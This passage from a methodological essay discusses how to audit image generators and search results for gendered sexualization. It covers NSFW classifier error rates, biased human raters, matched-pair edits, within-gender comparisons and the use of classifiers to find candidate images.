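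The four classifiers at the top do worse on generated pictures, and the two at the bottom do better. So an auditor can't assume errors always grow, or apply a standard adjustment to error rates from photographs.

The team also tested why some classifiers did worse. They took 20 sexual and 20 violent images that the classifiers had identified correctly, and used Stable Diffusion to redo each one as an oil painting at six strengths. They also arranged copies into grids. After discarding cases where the editing had changed the content, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally got fewer right as the style grew stronger and the grid larger. An audit that used a classifier's detection rate for photographs would therefore probably overestimate the rate for a generator that tends to produce painterly images. If the generator used that style more often for women than for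 men, the error would also differ by sex.

The F1 scores can't be used to correct a count, because they merge the two error rates and change with the share of sexual images. A classifier that catches 90% of sexual pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.90 if half the pictures are sexual, but 0.78 if a fifth are. Qu and colleagues collected their images by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the harmless ones may be closer to the borderline than pictures from a prompt like "a photo of a lawyer". Their results also don't separate women from men. The safest course is to label pictures from the generator under study, and to label a new sample whenever the generator changes.

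### People as measuring instruments

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the raters have a double standard, the corrected count will reproduce it, just as the perfect classifier reproduced the viewers' judgments in the earlier gym example. More labels would reduce the random error in the measured gap, but not the error from the double standard.

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an audit that relies on people's ratings and uses no NSFW classifier. The team wrote prompts for men, women and non-binary people with traits they classed as positive, negative or neutral, such as "bright" or "bloodshot" eyes. They generated 5,984 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model whose makers say they trained it only on safe images. Three people each answered eight questions about each of 1,200 pictures, balanced by gender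 and type of trait, including one that asked them to rate nudity or sexualization from 1 ("SFW") to 6 ("NSFW"). The 60 raters were all women who lived in the UK and used social media such as Instagram. Their agreement on this question was moderate, at 0.568 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Dinkar and colleagues report that pictures of women from neutral prompts got lower NSFW ratings than pictures of men with positive traits (by 0.62 points on average), men with negative traits (0.49) and women with negative traits (0.47). Most of these comparisons change the type of trait as well as the gender, so they don't necessarily contradict the audits that found women more sexualized. The fairest comparison is between women and men from neutral prompts, whose ratings differed by only 0.045 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

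The direction of the larger differences is also in some doubt. The team calculated them with a function from the software package statsmodels, which normally subtracts the average of the first group listed from that of the second, but they interpreted the table in the opposite order. If the table follows the software's usual order, the raters found the neutral pictures of women more sexual than the other groups in those comparisons, not less. The raw ratings would show which order is correct. The difference between neutral women and neutral men is near zero in either case.

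Even that result doesn't show that the generators treat women and men alike. The raters saw each prompt, including the gender and the trait, and nobody matched the pictures for clothing or pose. If the generators showed women in more revealing clothes than men, but these raters judged women's clothing more leniently, the two effects could cancel out. All the raters were women, so the study also can't show whether men would have answered differently.

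An auditor can make a double standard less likely by asking raters narrower questions. Raters could record whether genitals, buttocks or a bare chest are visible, whether the person is in underwear, and whether the pose is sexual. A computer would then apply the same written rule to everyone. "Are the buttocks visible?" leaves less to personal judgment than "Is this picture sexual?", although the question about the pose still requires judgment. To measure any double standard that remains, the auditor could show some raters a picture of a woman and others the same picture edited to show a man.

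### Matched pairs

The same kind of editing can divide an observed gap into the classifier's share and the generator's. In the first example, a classifier flagged 18% of a generator's pictures of women and 6% of its pictures of men. Suppose the researcher edits the women's pictures to show men in the same clothes, poses and settings, and the classifier now flags 7%. Then 11 of the 12 points come from the classifier's response to the person's sex, and 1 point comes from what the generator put in the pictures. If the classifier still flagged 17% of the edited pictures, 1 point would come from the classifier and 11 from the generator.

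Comparing matched pairs needs no human judgment of what is sexual, but the result depends on the editing. Software that turns a woman into a man may also remove her makeup, change her figure or lengthen her skirt, and any of these could affect the score. Clothing is a harder problem, because the Guardian's test with Mauro suggests that a man in a bra is unlikely to get a low score. If the classifier treats every bra as racy, the edited pictures will stay flagged, and the researcher will wrongly blame the generator. Matched pairs show how much the person's sex affects the score, but not whether the remaining flags are right.

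### Several classifiers

Running several classifiers on the same pictures takes less work, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate if they share a bias, as the three that Leu and colleagues tested did.

An auditor can test whether a generator makes more sexual pictures of women by using a classifier that is stricter with men, such as the vision-language models Zawadzka and Głomb found. Suppose she knows that, on pictures like hers, the classifier's false positive rate and detection rate are both at least as high for men as for women. If it still flags a larger share of the pictures of women, then a larger share of them must be sexual, apart from sampling error, because the classifier's bias could not produce that result. This test doesn't measure the size of the gap, and she would still have to label a sample of her own pictures to check the two rates.

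### Comparisons within one gender

DW's investigation of Google image searches compared women only with other women, as did Ghosh and Caliskan's comparison of countries. In DW's most controlled comparison, a search for "Brazilian women" returned 41 racy pictures out of 100, according to Google's classifier, while the same words in Portuguese returned 9. Both searches were for Brazilian women, so a tendency of the classifier to score them higher can't easily explain the difference. The difference would have to come from which pictures each search returned, though the English results might also show younger women or fewer headshots, and the classifier could be reacting to that.

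DW also used a measure that did not depend on the classifier. The journalists searched the titles of the pages the pictures came from for words such as "dating" and "hottest", then reviewed the matching sites by hand. Of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women", 61 led to sites with objectifying content, compared with 16 for "German women". This is better evidence about the sites than about the pictures, but a biased raciness score can't have produced the difference.

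In *Measuring Search Engine Bias in European Women's Image Results using Machine Learning*, Pisker, Dokic and Martinovic (2023) used a similar design for nine EU countries. They collected 100 pictures per country in each of three languages, English, Chinese and Russian, and ran them through a nudity classifier based on Yahoo's model. The scores differed significantly between languages for six countries. Spain had the highest average in all three languages. Its English average was 0.111 but its median was only 0.014, so a minority of high-scoring pictures produced most of the average. Only 16 of the 100 scored above 0.2, and a person could have checked those in a few minutes. The researchers also noticed that the women's ages varied between countries, which comparing only women does not control for.

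### Using the classifier only to find candidates

Some researchers use the classifier's scores only to choose which pictures to look at, as Birhane and Prabhu did with ImageNet. This works well for showing that a collection contains sexual pictures at all, since one confirmed example is enough, whatever the classifier's error rates.

Checking every flagged picture by hand removes the false positives, but it doesn't make the counts for women and men comparable, because nobody looks at the pictures the classifier missed. DW's manual review had the same limit. If the classifier catches 90% of the sexual pictures of women and 60% of those of men, a generator that produces sexual pictures of both at the same rate will still seem to sexualize women 1.5 times as often as men. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged pictures of each sex would show that the classifier missed some sexual pictures,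 although a sample of 100 would contain only a few of them.
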